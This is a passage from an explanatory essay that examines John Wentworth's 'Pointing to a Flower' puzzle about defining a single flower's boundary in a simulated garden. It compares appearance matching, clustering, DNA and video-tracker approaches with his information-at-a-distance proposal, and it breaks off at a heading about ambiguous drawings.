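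A flower has no such edge at the stalk. The closest case is the DNA-like chain in *Condensation dynamics of sticky and anchored flexible biopolymers*, where all the clusters are on one connected string. Standard methods for grouping galaxies would have returned the whole string as a single cluster. The chain bunches up inside a cluster and stretches out between clusters, so the researchers separated the clusters by density instead. A poppy's tissue doesn't thin out like that where the flower meets the stalk.

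People who run simulations also know in advance which particles to look at. Anderson and colleagues labelled the water-repelling beads as a separate type and left the water out of the simulation. Ignoring the garden's water would solve the problem of the bucket, but it would not separate the flower from its stalk, since both contain cellulose and proteins. A cut-off that suited a fresh petal might also break up the swollen flower from expansion microscopy, whose molecules are several times further apart.

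Mistakes also matter less in these studies. Researchers mostly want to know how many droplets there are, how big they get and how often they merge, and a few wrong links hardly affect an average. *Optimising self-assembly through time-dependent interactions* describes its method as "not perfect" and notes that it will miss some mergers and splits, which is reasonable when the aim is to show how crystals grow. Someone following a single poppy can't average out wrong links in this way.

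The cut-offs were chosen partly by eye. In *Condensation dynamics of sticky and anchored flexible biopolymers*, the researchers tried a range of settings on frames with obvious clusters. A short search distance split one dense area into several clusters, while a long one produced many short-lived clusters from random fluctuations. They settled on values that picked out compact, roughly egg-shaped stretches of chain, which matched their intuitive idea of a droplet. They also let a cluster drop below the standard for up to 5 or 10 seconds without losing its identity, and counted the larger cluster as the survivor of any merger. These choices are sensible, and a programmer could probably tune similar settings until the code followed one particular poppy. But the programmer would be judging each setting by whether the result looked like the flower, so the boundary would still depend on a person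 recognizing it.

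## Why not match appearance or look for things of the flower kind?

The researchers who tuned the droplet trackers judged their settings by eye, so a programmer might try to write code that can recognize the flower. The other three definitions that *Pointing to a Flower* rejects all take this approach. Each describes what the flower is like, and the code searches the garden for whatever fits the description.

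### Matching a picture

To match by appearance, the code renders a picture of the garden at time zero, cuts out the part inside the user's line and keeps it as a template. At each later step it renders a new picture, compares the template with every part of it, and returns the best match. Turnover causes no trouble because fresh water looks like old water, and motion causes none because the code searches the whole picture.

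Wentworth's counterexamples are that a flower grows and that its neighbours can look similar. Both apply on Friday, when the poppy has opened and its pot also holds a new bud. Suppose the code scores similarity from 0 to 1 and gives the open poppy 0.2 and the new bud 0.95. Any pass mark low enough to accept the poppy also accepts the new bud, so no pass mark picks out the poppy alone.

Using a neural network to measure similarity could make neighbouring poppies harder to tell apart. A network trained on pictures of many poppies opening might learn to score a bud and a bloom as alike, but it would then score any poppy bud and any poppy bloom as alike. Face identification avoids this problem because some proportions of a face differ between people and change slowly. A poppy bud has no similar features. Monday's picture shows the outside of two sepals, which drop off on Wednesday. Apart from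 a bit of stalk, Monday's and Friday's pictures show no surface in common, so the code has no detail to match between them.

The code could also use the pictures in between, replacing the template with each new match so that it only compares pictures taken moments apart. That is a much better method, but it is no longer the definition Wentworth rejected. The code would be following a path, as people did with the identical crosses, and using appearance only to take each small step. It would also have the same weakness as the renewed list of molecules, because nothing in the method would bring the template back once it slipped onto a neighbour's petal.

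### Finding a cluster

The droplet trackers grouped particles that were close together in space. Clustering can also group things that have similar properties. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, an essay on how categories work, describes a robin as a point in a space with a dimension for everything anyone could know about it, including its shape, its top flying speed and its DNA. Similar things lie near one another in this space, so robins form a cluster.

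The programmer could do the same for the garden by measuring the height, colour, water content and so on of many regions and plotting each region as a point. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of points that lie close to each other and far from the rest, without anyone specifying the groups in advance. On this definition, the flower is an instance of the pattern that the region inside the user's line belongs to.

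Clustering copes with growth better than a template does. If the garden has poppies at every stage, half-open ones will lie between the buds and the blooms, and the algorithm may put them all in one long cluster. But it needs the other poppies, and Wentworth's counterexample is that there may not be any. A lone object, such as the lump of bonfire glass, would be a single point, which isn't enough to form a cluster.

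If the garden has only one poppy, the code has no cluster to find. Having more poppies doesn't solve the problem. In a garden with 200, the code could find an excellent cluster, but it would have no way to tell which poppy the user meant.

The code also has to select which regions to plot. It can't measure a flower's height until it has marked off a set of particles as a candidate, and $N$ particles form $2^N$ possible sets. The programmer also has to choose the measurements and how much each one counts. If colour counts for a lot, a red poppy may be grouped with red geraniums, but if the shape of the seed capsule counts for more, it will be grouped with poppies of other colours. Both groupings are real patterns in the garden, and which one is useful depends on what someone wants to predict.

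### Membranes and DNA

The most elaborate of the rejected definitions identifies the flower by its DNA. The code would find every lipid bilayer (the double layer of fatty molecules that encloses a cell) in the garden and read the DNA inside it. It would then compare that DNA with a consensus sequence, made by aligning all the DNA inside the user's original line and taking the most common letter at each position. The flower would be whatever lies inside the bilayers with roughly matching DNA, plus anything within a few microns of them.

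The definition uses a consensus so that a careless drawing that includes a greenfly still picks out the flower, whose cells far outnumber the insect's. "Roughly" allows for the copying errors that build up as cells divide. The extra few microns include the cell walls and the wax on the petals, which lie outside the membranes.

The definition does well on the four basic requirements. Cells replace their molecules but keep the sequence, and a growing flower copies the same sequence into its new cells. The code can search for that sequence anywhere in the garden. It can also tell apart two poppies that look identical, as long as they grew from seeds that differ enough. The definition also passes the bucket test, since the water has no membranes or DNA.

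Wentworth's main counterexample is the swollen flower from expansion microscopy, whose cells have burst. The pressed poppy supports the same point and is harder to dispute. Drying usually ruptures the membranes in its petals, but most people would still call it the same flower. The lump of glass and cuttings from one plant are counterexamples too. Some garden plants pollinate themselves, and after enough generations their seedlings can be nearly as alike as cuttings.

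The definition also has trouble with an ordinary poppy. The leaves, stalk and roots have the same DNA as the flower, so the code would return the whole plant. If the second bud grows from the same root, the code would return that too. It would also include the sepals on the soil until their cells broke down. It might include pollen on a bee's legs, because a pollen grain carries half the plant's DNA.

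Cells in different parts of a plant use different genes, so the code could separate the flower from its stalk by reading the messenger RNA in each cell and keeping only the cells that are using the genes for petals and other flower parts. This might well find the edge that the density rule in the last section could not. But the programmer would be writing down what botanists know about flowers, and none of it would help with the next object, the lump of glass, which would need its own rules.

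### Why a description of a kind isn't enough

The three definitions have the same fault, and it is easiest to see in symbols. Let $D$ be a description, meaning a rule that takes a region $A$ at one moment and scores it by its internal properties alone. Those properties might be its colours, its measurements or its DNA. If two regions $A$ and $B$ have the same properties, then

$$D(A) = D(B).$$

A pointer has to return one of them and leave out the other, so it needs information that $D$ doesn't contain, such as where each region is or how it came to be there. The user's drawing supplies this information at time zero, because it goes around one bud and not the other. All three definitions discard it and use the drawing only as a sample of what a flower is like.

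A description vague enough to cover the poppy as bud, bloom and capsule also covers its neighbours at all those stages. Adding enough detail to exclude the neighbours also excludes the poppy after it has changed.

An exact description could still work if it used details that vary between flowers and stay the same within one flower. People identify each other by fingerprints for this reason. It wouldn't take many details. Suppose the garden has 1,000 poppies, and the code records $k$ yes-or-no facts about each, all as random as a coin toss. There are 499,500 pairs of poppies, so the expected number of pairs that agree on every fact is

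$$\frac{499{,}500}{2^k}.$$

With 10 facts, this is 488 pairs. With 20 it is about half a pair, and with 30 it is less than a thousandth of a pair. The arrangement of veins in a petal probably contains far more than 30 such facts, so almost any two flowers differ somewhere, unless they are exact copies.

The hard part is knowing which details will last. Someone who recorded 30 facts about the sepals on Monday would have nothing to compare by Thursday. A description that picks out one flower therefore depends on knowing how that flower changes, and a snapshot at time zero doesn't contain that information.

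### Is image recognition enough?

The commenter who called the puzzle a small extension of image recognition also objected more generally that abstraction is a distraction from the task. In the comments on *Pointing to a Flower*, the commenter argued that people recognise things with something like a deep neural network, whose workings they can't observe, and use abstraction afterwards to communicate. People can't transmit their whole internal representation of a flower, so they send a compressed version, the word "flower". Abstraction may also help them guess about new cases, such as what will happen if they eat a flower. On this view, Wentworth had mistaken a tool of language for the mechanism of perception, and his bounding box through space and time mixed the two.

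Wentworth agreed that perception doesn't depend on abstraction. But he thought people clearly have a notion of "flower" that involves more than how flowers look, and he wanted to reconstruct that notion. His earlier point about similar-looking flowers supports this. Another reader objected that the commenter had paid too little attention to guessing about new cases, because abstraction may be much of the reason people can learn from few examples. That matters here, since the code gets one drawing.

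Wentworth also argued that his own approach would still work if the simulator switched from classical to quantum physics, and challenged the commenter to try that with a neural network. This is a good objection to a network that reads the simulator's raw data, because a network trained on tables of positions and velocities would be useless when the table held the quantities of a quantum model. The objection is weaker against a network that looks at pictures. Someone would have to write a new renderer for the quantum simulator, but the poppy would then look the same as before and the network would still work. A picture-based pointer therefore needs someone to connect each new model to pictures, which is a real problem but a smaller one than Wentworth implied.

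### Are human concepts just clusters?

A second commenter suspected that the brain's notion of a flower is close to the definition Wentworth had rejected, a recurring pattern found by clustering, but that people can also combine patterns they already know. Someone who knows "rubber" and "wine glass" would recognise a rubber wine glass at once, even if they had never seen one.

The addition answers part of Wentworth's counterexample. A person who has never seen anything like the lump from the bonfire still knows about glass and about lumps, so the lump fits familiar kinds better than it seemed to. But "lump of glass" still describes a kind, and if the bonfire had left two lumps, the combined pattern would fit both.

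The commenter argued that if people use clusters, a completely different method like Wentworth's is unlikely to give the same answers reliably. Either it will often produce results that people find unintuitive, or it will rely on human intuition in some way its inventor hasn't noticed. The commenter could not point to a specific error, though.

Wentworth replied that the two methods are more similar than they look. People believe a flower's inner structure stays much the same from day to day, even though they don't see it. He said they do this by comparing possible explanations of what they see, roughly as in Bayesian statistics, and inferring hidden variables that would produce the predictable patterns. Those hidden variables are the flower's low-level structure. Clustering starts from an observer's data and works back to the structure, whereas Wentworth wanted to start from the structure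 so that the result would depend less on what a particular observer saw.

The commenter then asked whether recurring patterns and stable low-level structure always go together. The commenter said that some patterns, such as "emotion", "grammar", "running" and "cold", seemed to have no such structure behind them, but could not think of a stable structure that people would fail to see as a pattern once someone pointed it out. Wentworth accepted both points.

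This makes it plausible that clustering and Wentworth's method agree on physical objects, though his method admittedly doesn't cover every concept people have. But it settles less than it seems to, because the discussion moved between two sorts of recurrence. A pattern can recur across many flowers, which identifies the kind, or across many moments in the life of one flower, which identifies the individual. Clustering could find the second sort if each point represented one flower at one moment and the measurements included lasting details such as the veins. The points for one poppy would then sit close together, apart from the points for its neighbours. Wentworth's reply works for this version of clustering, but the version he had rejected uses the first sort of recurrence, and his counterexample to it still stands.

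### Video trackers with a memory

The first commenter's best reply was that commercial trackers already use history as well as appearance, which combines the two methods that failed separately. Such a tracker can use learned knowledge of what things look like to find an object's edge in each frame, and use the sequence of frames to determine which object it is.

Segment Anything Model 2, which Meta released in 2024, is a well-known example. The user clicks on an object in one frame of a video, or draws a box or an outline. The program then outlines the same object in the other frames. It works through the video in order:

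1. A neural network turns the new frame into a grid of numbers that describe what is visible in each part of the picture.
2. The program compares this grid with its memory, which holds the frame the user marked and a few recent frames, together with the outlines for them.
3. From the comparison, it predicts which pixels in the new frame belong to the object. It also estimates whether the object is visible at all, so it can return nothing while something is in the way.
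4. It adds the new frame and outline to the memory, and an older one drops out.

The memory also includes what the designers call an "object pointer", a short list of numbers that summarises the object. Pylyshyn and Storm used the word "pointer" for something that contained no description. Meta's version mostly describes the object, and the continuity comes from how the program keeps updating that description.

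The program doesn't need training on the particular object or a name for its kind. This greatly weakens Wentworth's complaint about training data, since a user can outline one flower and leave the rest to the program. A later version, Segment Anything Model 3 (2025), also accepts a short phrase and outlines everything that fits it. It has one component to detect matching objects and another, with a memory, to follow each of them, so its designers also treated finding the kind and following the individual as separate jobs.

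The poppy would still be difficult to track. The frame the user marked stays in memory, which normally protects against drift, but here it shows the poppy as it was on Monday, in bud. By Friday, that image looks more like the new bud than like the poppy, so it could pull the outline towards the wrong flower. The recent frames counteract this only if the outline was right in them, and they may no longer be much help if the gardener stands in front of the pot for long enough.

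Small chances of error also add up over a week. At 25 frames a second, a week of video has about 15 million frames. If the outline had a one in ten million chance of jumping to another flower at each frame, it would have only a 22% chance of staying on the poppy all week. The real chance can't be worked out from the design alone and has to be measured on footage with look-alikes, obstructions and changing shapes.

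A simulated garden would be easier than a real one in some respects. The programmer can place cameras anywhere, light the garden at night and render extra frames whenever the wind gets up. Several cameras would also help with the fact that the tracker returns pixels when the user wants particles. Let $M_{c,t}$ be the outline from camera $c$ at step $t$, and let $\pi_c(x_i)$ be the place where particle $i$ would appear in that camera's picture. The code could then return

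$$R_t = \{\, i : \pi_c(x_i) \in M_{c,t} \text{ for every camera } c \,\}.$$

A particle counts as part of the flower if it falls inside the flower's outline in every camera's view. This rule includes particles inside the petals, which no camera sees. It may also wrongly include the air in the poppy's cup and a small bee sitting there, since both can fall within every outline. A leaf in front of one camera would cut a piece out of the flower unless the code ignored that camera for the particles behind the leaf. These are engineering problems that a programmer could probably reduce a good deal.

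If a tracker did follow the poppy all week, the commenter would be right that something close to existing software can do the job Wentworth set, at least for a flower that stays visible. The tracker would meet Wentworth's standard in the cases people usually care about, which would be a serious success.

A tracker would not give the definition that the puzzle asks for. Meta trained the program on footage in which people had drawn or corrected many of the outlines, so where it draws an outline depends on those people's judgments. The second commenter worried that human intuition might enter Wentworth's method unnoticed, and a tracker openly uses that intuition as training data. A programmer who asked why the outline crosses the stalk at one point and not a millimetre lower would find only a very large set of learned numbers.

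The tracker would also depend on what shows on the surface. The swollen flower is almost all water, so it would be nearly invisible in an ordinary picture. And if someone held up a cloth, swapped the poppy for a good silk copy and took the cloth away, the tracker would probably follow the copy. A person watching would too, but on learning about the swap they would agree that the real poppy had been behind the cloth all along. So people mean more by "this flower" than what they can follow by sight, and a pointer that only imitates their watching would miss the difference between the poppy and the copy. The simulator's data would show that difference at once, since silk has no cells or veins.

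### The six definitions compared

The table sets all six rejected definitions against Wentworth's four requirements, with the other cases that each gets wrong.

| The flower is ... | Turnover | Motion | Growth | Similar flowers | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the molecules first inside the line | No | Yes | No | Yes | Never reports that the flower has rotted |
| whatever is inside the line's original position | Yes | No | No | Only if nothing moves | Never reports that the flower has rotted |
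| whatever looks like the original | Yes | Yes | No | No | A silk copy; the swollen flower |
| an instance of a recurring pattern | Yes | Yes | Only if the cluster covers every stage | No | A flower or lump of glass unlike anything else |
| the connected dense region | Yes | Yes | Yes, but keeps fallen parts | Only if nothing dense connects them | The bucket of water; the stalk |
| membranes with matching DNA, and what is close to them | Yes | Yes | Yes, but keeps fallen parts | Not if they share DNA | Burst cells; the lump of glass; the stalk |

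## Can the boundary be found from where information goes?

Wentworth's own answer starts from the fact that little of a flower's detail reaches the rest of the garden. A gardener across the lawn can see a poppy's colour and outline, but wouldn't see any difference if two cells deep inside a petal swapped places. In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth proposes drawing the boundary so that such detail stays inside it.

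### The flower, the air and the far garden

The proposal sorts the simulation's variables into three groups. $X$ contains the variables inside the flower's boundary. $Y$ contains the far-away variables, such as those of the gardener, the fence and the other plants. $Z$ contains the noisy variables in between, mostly the air close to the flower. The flower affects the far garden through $Z$, where the jostling of molecules destroys most of the detail. What gets through is the summary $f(X)$, the information about the flower that matters to the far-away variables. In symbols, a summary has to satisfy

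$$P(Y \mid f(X)) = P(Y \mid X).$$

Someone who knows only the summary can then predict the far garden as well as someone who knows every molecule in the flower. A complete copy of $X$ would satisfy this too, so the useful summary is the smallest one that does.

For a poppy, the summary includes the shape of its outer surface, which affects the drag on air currents, the paths of insects and raindrops, and the image in an observer's eye. It leaves out the relative positions of the cells inside. In *Public Static*, a more careful account of the same idea, Wentworth gives the example of typing "4+3" into a computer. The voltages in the chip affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers they represent.

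Wentworth's "telephone theorem", which he describes in the podcast interview AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), gives the claim about noise some mathematical support. The theorem applies to worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. In such a world, information travels very far only if each stage passes it on almost perfectly, and all other information is eventually lost. But the theorem describes what happens as distance grows without limit, and the distances in a garden are short.

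The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the summary will be small. In his slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth treats its size as an empirical question. For one example, he lists how strongly each of several separate patterns links a set of variables to others far away. The strongest scores 598,000, the next 121 and the third 0.19, so a single number would capture nearly all of the link. Nobody seems to have made such a list for a flower.

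### A boundary drawn through time

The boundary must specify what belongs to $X$ at every step, but the user's drawing does so only at time zero. Wentworth draws a second boundary around the first to mark where "far away" begins.

Suppose the gardener carries the pot to the terrace on Tuesday and the boundary stays in the greenhouse. Monday's flower is then in $X$, but Tuesday's is in $Y$. The cells have kept their relative positions overnight, so Monday's flower predicts Tuesday's in great detail, and all that detail has to go into the summary. If the boundary moves to the terrace with the flower, Monday's and Tuesday's flowers are both in $X$, and the summary can leave the detail out.

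Wentworth therefore defines the true flower by a locally minimal boundary, meaning one for which every small change would make the required summary larger.

### Counting the bits

A toy garden with 50 flowers and a gardener shows how large the difference can be. Each flower has 1,000 independent bits of lasting internal structure, all equally likely to be 0 or 1. Twenty of these bits affect the surroundings, and the other 980 are hidden. We consider two moments, before and after the flowers move, and assume for now that no bit changes between them. The user has drawn a line around one flower at the first moment.

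| Where the boundary goes after the move | Bits in the summary |
|---|---|
| With the flower | 20 |
| With the flower, except for a petal that holds 100 of the hidden bits | 120 |
| It stays where the flower was | 1,000 |
| To a neighbouring flower | 2,000 |
| Around the whole garden | At least 49,000 |

The total for the neighbour is 2,000 bits because two flowers cross the boundary, each carrying 1,000 bits. The chosen flower starts inside and ends outside, while the neighbour does the opposite. If the boundary expands to include the whole garden, the other 49 flowers cross it.

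Real flowers change, so suppose each bit has a 10% chance of flipping during the move. Each bit of the flower's structure before the move then shares 0.531 bits of information with the same bit afterwards, as with the careless copying machine described earlier. The total for the boundary that stays behind is 531 bits, or 540 if the gardener remembers exactly how the 20 visible bits looked before the move. The boundary that follows the flower still needs only 20 bits about the original flower.

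The 531 bits measure how much information the summary contains about the far garden. The summary itself is 1,000 bits long, because every one of the original 1,000 bits changes the odds for the matching bit in the moved flower, and a summary that gives the right odds has to record them all. Wentworth's definition could be read as minimising either number. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of his theory by three other researchers, compares a later version of the idea to the deterministic information bottleneck, which minimises the summary's entropy. On that reading, the number to minimise would still be 1,000 bits. The best boundary here is the same on either reading, but it could differ if the candidates were closer.

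The minimum has to be local because the best boundary overall is useless. A boundary that contains the whole garden at both moments, including the gardener, needs no summary, since nothing remains outside to predict. This boundary doesn't match the drawing, but Wentworth wants the code to correct careless drawings, and code that kept correcting until it found the lowest score would end up there. The score would have to rise first, from 20 bits for a boundary around one flower to 40 for two and 1,000 for all 50. It drops to zero only when the boundary takes in the gardener as well. Code that accepts only small improvements would stop at the single flower.

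The toy garden tests whether the boundary follows the flower through time, but not whether it has the right shape. Because the bits are independent, a boundary around half the flower at both moments would need only about 10 bits. The boundary here encloses the whole flower only because it was drawn that way. In a real flower, the veins on one side of a cut continue on the other, so a boundary that cuts through them should need extra bits.

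### How precisely does this locate the edge?

Detail adds to the summary only if it reaches $Y$, so the boundary can be wrong by up to the width of $Z$ without adding to the summary. Wentworth imagines an outer boundary three metres from the flower. With a gap that wide, the inner boundary could trail two metres behind the flower, since the flower would still count as "nearby".

The programmer could make the gap narrower, but noise would then have less room to destroy detail. This may not matter much in air, because an air molecule collides with others several billion times a second. A gap much thinner than a petal might be enough. A simulation could measure how thin the gap can be, but *Pointing to a Flower* gives no figure.

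A gap also penalizes slow mistakes less than fast ones. Suppose the boundary slides off the flower so slowly that each part spends ten steps in the gap before it counts as far away, and each bit has a 10% chance of flipping at every step. By then each bit shares less than a hundredth of a bit of information with its original value, so the penalty for losing the whole flower is only about 8 bits. Veins that last as long as the petal would protect against this, unlike details that change every day.

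The proposal does well at the stalk, where the density rule failed. If the boundary slips a centimetre down the stalk between Monday and Tuesday, it takes in cells that were outside on Monday. Those cells have barely changed, so the summary has to include them. The cut therefore stays where the user made it, but this doesn't show that the user cut in the right place. In a uniform stalk, a cut slightly lower at every moment would let through about the same information, so the minimum would be flat there.

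The toy garden leaves out DNA. The poppy's leaves, which lie outside the boundary, contain the same genome as its flower. Unless the observer already knows that genome, the summary has to include its billions of letters. Moving the boundary slightly doesn't change this, so the flower can still be a local minimum. But the bits that determine where the edge goes would be a tiny part of the total, which makes the edge hard to find with code that has to estimate the total.

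### The earlier counterexamples

Wentworth checks the proposal against his list of counterexamples and marks every one "not a problem". He gives arguments for only some of these answers.

He argues the case of motion in detail, and the same argument covers turnover. If the boundary followed Monday's molecules out into the garden, the new molecules in the petals would be outside it. They would still be arranged in Monday's pattern of veins, so the summary would have to include that pattern.

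The proposal also distinguishes between similar flowers. Two poppies may look the same from across the lawn, but their hidden details differ, and the details of both count against a boundary that jumps from one to the other. This works even for cuttings from one plant, as long as their veins and cells are arranged differently. Because the proposal never compares the object with others of its kind, it can also handle the lump of bonfire glass, whose atoms hardly move.

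For growth, Wentworth says only that mutual information "still follows the same pattern". This is partly true of the poppy. Its petals and ovary were already folded up inside Monday's bud, so the user's line enclosed much of the structure visible in Friday's bloom. But the proposal gives the wrong answer when the petals fall. If they hold 600 of the flower's hidden bits, leaving them out of the boundary adds 600 bits to the summary. The boundary with the shortest summary would therefore enclose the seed capsule and, separately, the petals on the soil until they rotted. The density rule had the same fault. Counting the fallen petals as "nearby" would hide the problem only while they lay close to the plant.

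Wentworth responds to the bucket example by saying that water should wipe out detail about as well as air, if not better. He doesn't argue for this, but it is hard to doubt, since the molecules in a liquid are always in contact. His response on expansion microscopy has better support. He points out that the technique would be useless if it lost the specimen's structure, and biologists have measured the distortion from swelling and found it small.

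Wentworth says the code can close the boundary when the flower rots, because everything long afterwards should be roughly independent of the flower. This is a sensible reason to return the error. If the code closed the boundary around a fresh poppy, a lot of information would cross it, because the poppy is still there a moment later with all its structure. As the structure disappears, less information would cross. A poppy pressed in a book keeps much of its structure, so the code would go on returning it. Wentworth doesn't say how little information must cross before the code should close the boundary.

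Objects without lasting internal detail are harder to identify this way. The molecules in a water droplet rearrange themselves constantly, and little lasts except its size, position and speed. These affect the surroundings, so they belong in the summary whether or not the boundary follows the droplet. The proposal therefore gives little reason to choose a boundary that does, although ordinary tracking software follows droplets well.

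### A world without chance

The bit counts need uncertainty, which exists in a deterministic world only because an observer doesn't know all the details. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, asked Wentworth where the probabilities would come from. Wentworth used billiard balls as an example. Each collision roughly doubles an error, so if someone misjudges a ball's position by a nanometre, the error exceeds the width of a ball after about 26 collisions. He argued that nobody can avoid such errors because the atoms in one person can't encode the state of every other atom in the universe. Filan asked whether the universe might have started in a state simple enough to encode, but they didn't pursue the question.

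Wentworth turned to causes to make the flower independent of what an observer knows. Even a world without chance has facts about what would happen after an intervention, which is a change made from outside the system. Under *causal abstraction*, $f(X)$ must also contain whatever is needed to predict the far-away variables after interventions on either the flower or the far garden.

In the toy garden, this gives the same counts without any probabilities. Suppose someone flips a hidden bit before the move. If the boundary has stayed behind, the flipped bit is now far away with the flower, so the summary has to include it. The same goes for all 1,000. If the boundary has followed the flower, the flip changes nothing in the far garden, and the summary needs only the 20 visible bits.

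Other researchers have worked out causal abstraction in more detail. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which a function translates the states of a low-level model into states of a high-level one. The function has to "commute" with interventions, meaning that changing something in the low-level model, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change first and then running the high-level model. Wentworth discusses some of these definitions in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. They could help to check a proposed boundary, but the garden puzzle supplies only the low-level model and a drawing.

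The larger difficulty is chaos. An air molecule by the fence might go left or right depending on whether an odd or even number of the flower's bits are ones. Flipping any hidden bit sends it the other way, so the summary has to record whether the number is odd. With a thousand such molecules, each depending on a different combination of bits, the summary may need all 1,000 bits even when the boundary follows the flower, which would then be no better than a boundary that stays behind. Real air is probably like this, since small changes in a petal eventually affect the path of every molecule nearby.

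Wentworth expects chaos to make small interventions look like noise, but he calls this answer "very hand-wavy". In *Public Static* he accepts that we can't expect an abstraction to hold under every intervention. For instance, a model of a fluid needn't hold when someone pushes all the molecules in one region into a corner. He suggests a weaker test in which the intervention sets only the summary, and the simulator picks the remaining details at random from those consistent with that summary.

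For the flower, the weaker test seems to allow too much. If the simulator picks the hidden bits at random, the molecule by the fence becomes random, which is what Wentworth wants. But the hidden bits of a flower that has left the boundary also become random, and a 20-bit summary correctly predicts that they are, so the boundary that stays behind needs only 20 bits too. The test also brings probability back, because someone has to choose the distribution the simulator picks from. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define abstraction for deterministic models partly so that the "right" choice of distribution can't hide differences between two models.

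A programmer might instead allow every intervention but ignore far-away effects smaller than a cell. That would count the moved veins but not the scattered molecules, at least until chaos produced larger effects. But the cut-off would be another human choice. Causal abstraction is a promising way to find the boundary without relying on an observer, though so far it works only in worlds much simpler than a garden. In 2022, Wentworth still listed deterministic computation as a loophole.

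### Microwaves and the meaning of "far away"

A physicist three metres from the poppy could probably map its insides without touching it, perhaps using microwaves. If such signals constantly carry fine detail out of the flower, the summary might have to include that detail wherever we draw the boundary.

Wentworth first replies that the boundary divides the model's variables, which don't have to be divided by distance, so the programmer can count the microwaves as "nearby". Once the microwaves hit other molecules, noise should soon destroy the information they carry, unless someone has set up an instrument to detect it. His second reply is that "far away" should mean the variables inside other high-level objects. Microwaves then matter only if they carry information from one object to another.

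The problem is smaller than it looks, even with an instrument. Suppose a scanner records 300 of the toy flower's hidden bits. The boundary that follows the flower then needs 320 bits, while the one that stays behind still needs 1,000. The first boundary loses this advantage only if the scanner records everything. That case raises a question about copies, which belongs with other ambiguous drawings.

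The first reply gives the programmer too much freedom, though. If anything can count as "nearby", so can the flower on the terrace, and then the boundary in the greenhouse needs only 20 bits. The second reply restricts this freedom sensibly, but it assumes somebody has already found the other objects. To find the poppy, the code would need the gardener's location, and the gardener's boundary may depend on where the poppy is.

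*Public Static* has a version of the definition that the code could use to look for all the objects at once. The programmer divides the model into many parts, each with its own summary, and requires any parts that are far from one another to be independent once their summaries are known. The programmer still has to choose which parts are far apart.

In his AXRP interview, Wentworth defined "far away" using nested Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of an object independent of the outside. Each blanket encloses the one before, and something is far away if many blankets separate it from the object. Filan pointed out that the blankets could be packed closely or loosely, so they don't measure distance, and Wentworth agreed. Filan also imagined a house that beams out *The Simpsons* in one direction and its residents' heart rates in another,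 and Wentworth accepted that blankets drawn in different directions can give different summaries. Similarly, predicting the poppy's effect on a gardener who looks at it would require different information from predicting its effect on the soil that takes in its fallen pollen.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth's 2022 revision, tries to avoid choosing which direction counts as far. It erases one variable, fills it in again using the others, and repeats this many times across the model. The information that survives is the summary. In a spinning gear, for example, the speed of rotation survives because any patch of metal reveals it.

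The revision has two drawbacks for tracking a poppy. It summarizes the whole model without drawing a boundary around one object, and its exact results concern information that survives indefinitely. Wentworth gives the example of a coin toss and a written record that is wrong 10% of the time. Each round of erasing and refilling has about a 20% chance of losing the original result, so almost nothing remains after 100 rounds. A poppy's structure also changes a little every day, and the original proposal follows the poppy using this kind of gradually lost information.

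### A boundary that chases the particles

A boundary in spacetime can have any shape. It could enclose the flower and every particle that has touched it, following those particles wherever they go. Less information would then escape to the far garden, so this boundary might need a smaller summary than the flower's true boundary.

Wentworth's reply is to charge for complexity. The score for a boundary $B$ would then be something like

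$$\text{bits in } f(X) + \lambda \times \text{bits needed to describe } B,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much complexity counts. *Pointing to a Flower* proposes the charge in a sentence, without a formula or a value for $\lambda$.

The penalty is large enough to exclude the strange boundary if the description has to list particles. Picking out one molecule among $10^{23}$ takes about 76 bits, nearly four times as many as the toy flower's entire summary. But a real flower's outline also takes many bits to describe. Suppose a poppy has 100 square centimetres of petal surface, and describing its position takes one bit per square millimetre. The outline then takes 10,000 bits at each moment. A plain box around the flower needs only six coordinates, or about 80 bits at millimetre precision in a garden ten metres across. With $\lambda = 1$, the box scores much better than the outline, even though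 it includes the air and any bees around the flower. Lowering $\lambda$ lets the boundary fit more closely, but it also reduces the penalty on strange boundaries.

The true outline needs a long description unless the programmer lets the description refer to the simulation's own data, for instance by following the surfaces of dense tissue. But then the strange boundary may also have a short description, "every particle that has touched what was inside the user's line". Some language for describing boundaries may avoid both problems, but nobody has specified it, and a language with a ready-made word for "flower" would defeat the purpose. A complexity penalty is probably necessary, but this one is too vague to decide between a box and an outline.

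### People who have never seen inside a flower

The proposal relies on hidden structure, yet people can follow a poppy without knowing anything about its cells. Wentworth replies, as in the discussion of clustering, that people only need to believe the structure exists and lasts.

This is his most convincing reply. In the toy garden, the count is 1,000 bits only for an observer who doesn't already know the bits, so the method depends on the observer's ignorance. The reply also gives the summary $f(X)$ a natural meaning, as everything someone could learn about the flower from a distance, without cutting it open or using a microscope. People's idea of a flower plausibly consists mostly of such information.

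It doesn't show that people track things this way. The students who followed identical crosses on a screen had no reason to think the crosses had insides. People may follow a poppy mainly by its unbroken path and think about its hidden structure only when the path is in doubt, as after the swap for a silk copy. That would still be enough for Wentworth's purpose, since his standard covers only the code's answers.

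### How would the code search?

Wentworth calls his proposal "formalizable" but not yet formalised, and suggests trying it on a wave before a flower. Even if "far away" and the complexity penalty were defined, the code would still need a way to find the boundary.

The obvious method is to carry the drawing forward from one step to the next, try small changes to the whole boundary through time, and keep any that lower the score. When renewing a list of molecules, each step inherited the last one's mistakes, but here a mistake at any step adds bits to the total, so the code can go back and correct it. "Small" also needs a definition. If the code moves the boundary one molecule at a time, it may stop at a tiny dip in the score, and if it moves the boundary by half a metre, it may jump to another flower.

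Scoring even one boundary would be difficult. Mutual information depends on how the garden might have been, so it has to be calculated across many possible runs of the simulation. A boundary fixed in space would enclose the flower in a run where the wind bends the poppy to the left, but only air in a run where the wind bends it to the right. The programmer could use only runs in which the flower takes the same path and the hidden details differ, but choosing those runs requires knowing the flower's path. Otherwise the boundary has to be a rule that adapts to each run, and such a rule is already a pointer to the flower.

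The code also couldn't measure the information by brute force. A thousand bits can take about $10^{301}$ values, too many to cover with repeated runs, so the code would have to assume that most variables depend directly on only a few others. Wentworth makes that assumption in his later work. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he judged the calculation roughly manageable but still too slow for the large models where he expected to find anything interesting.

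## What if more than one object fits the drawing?

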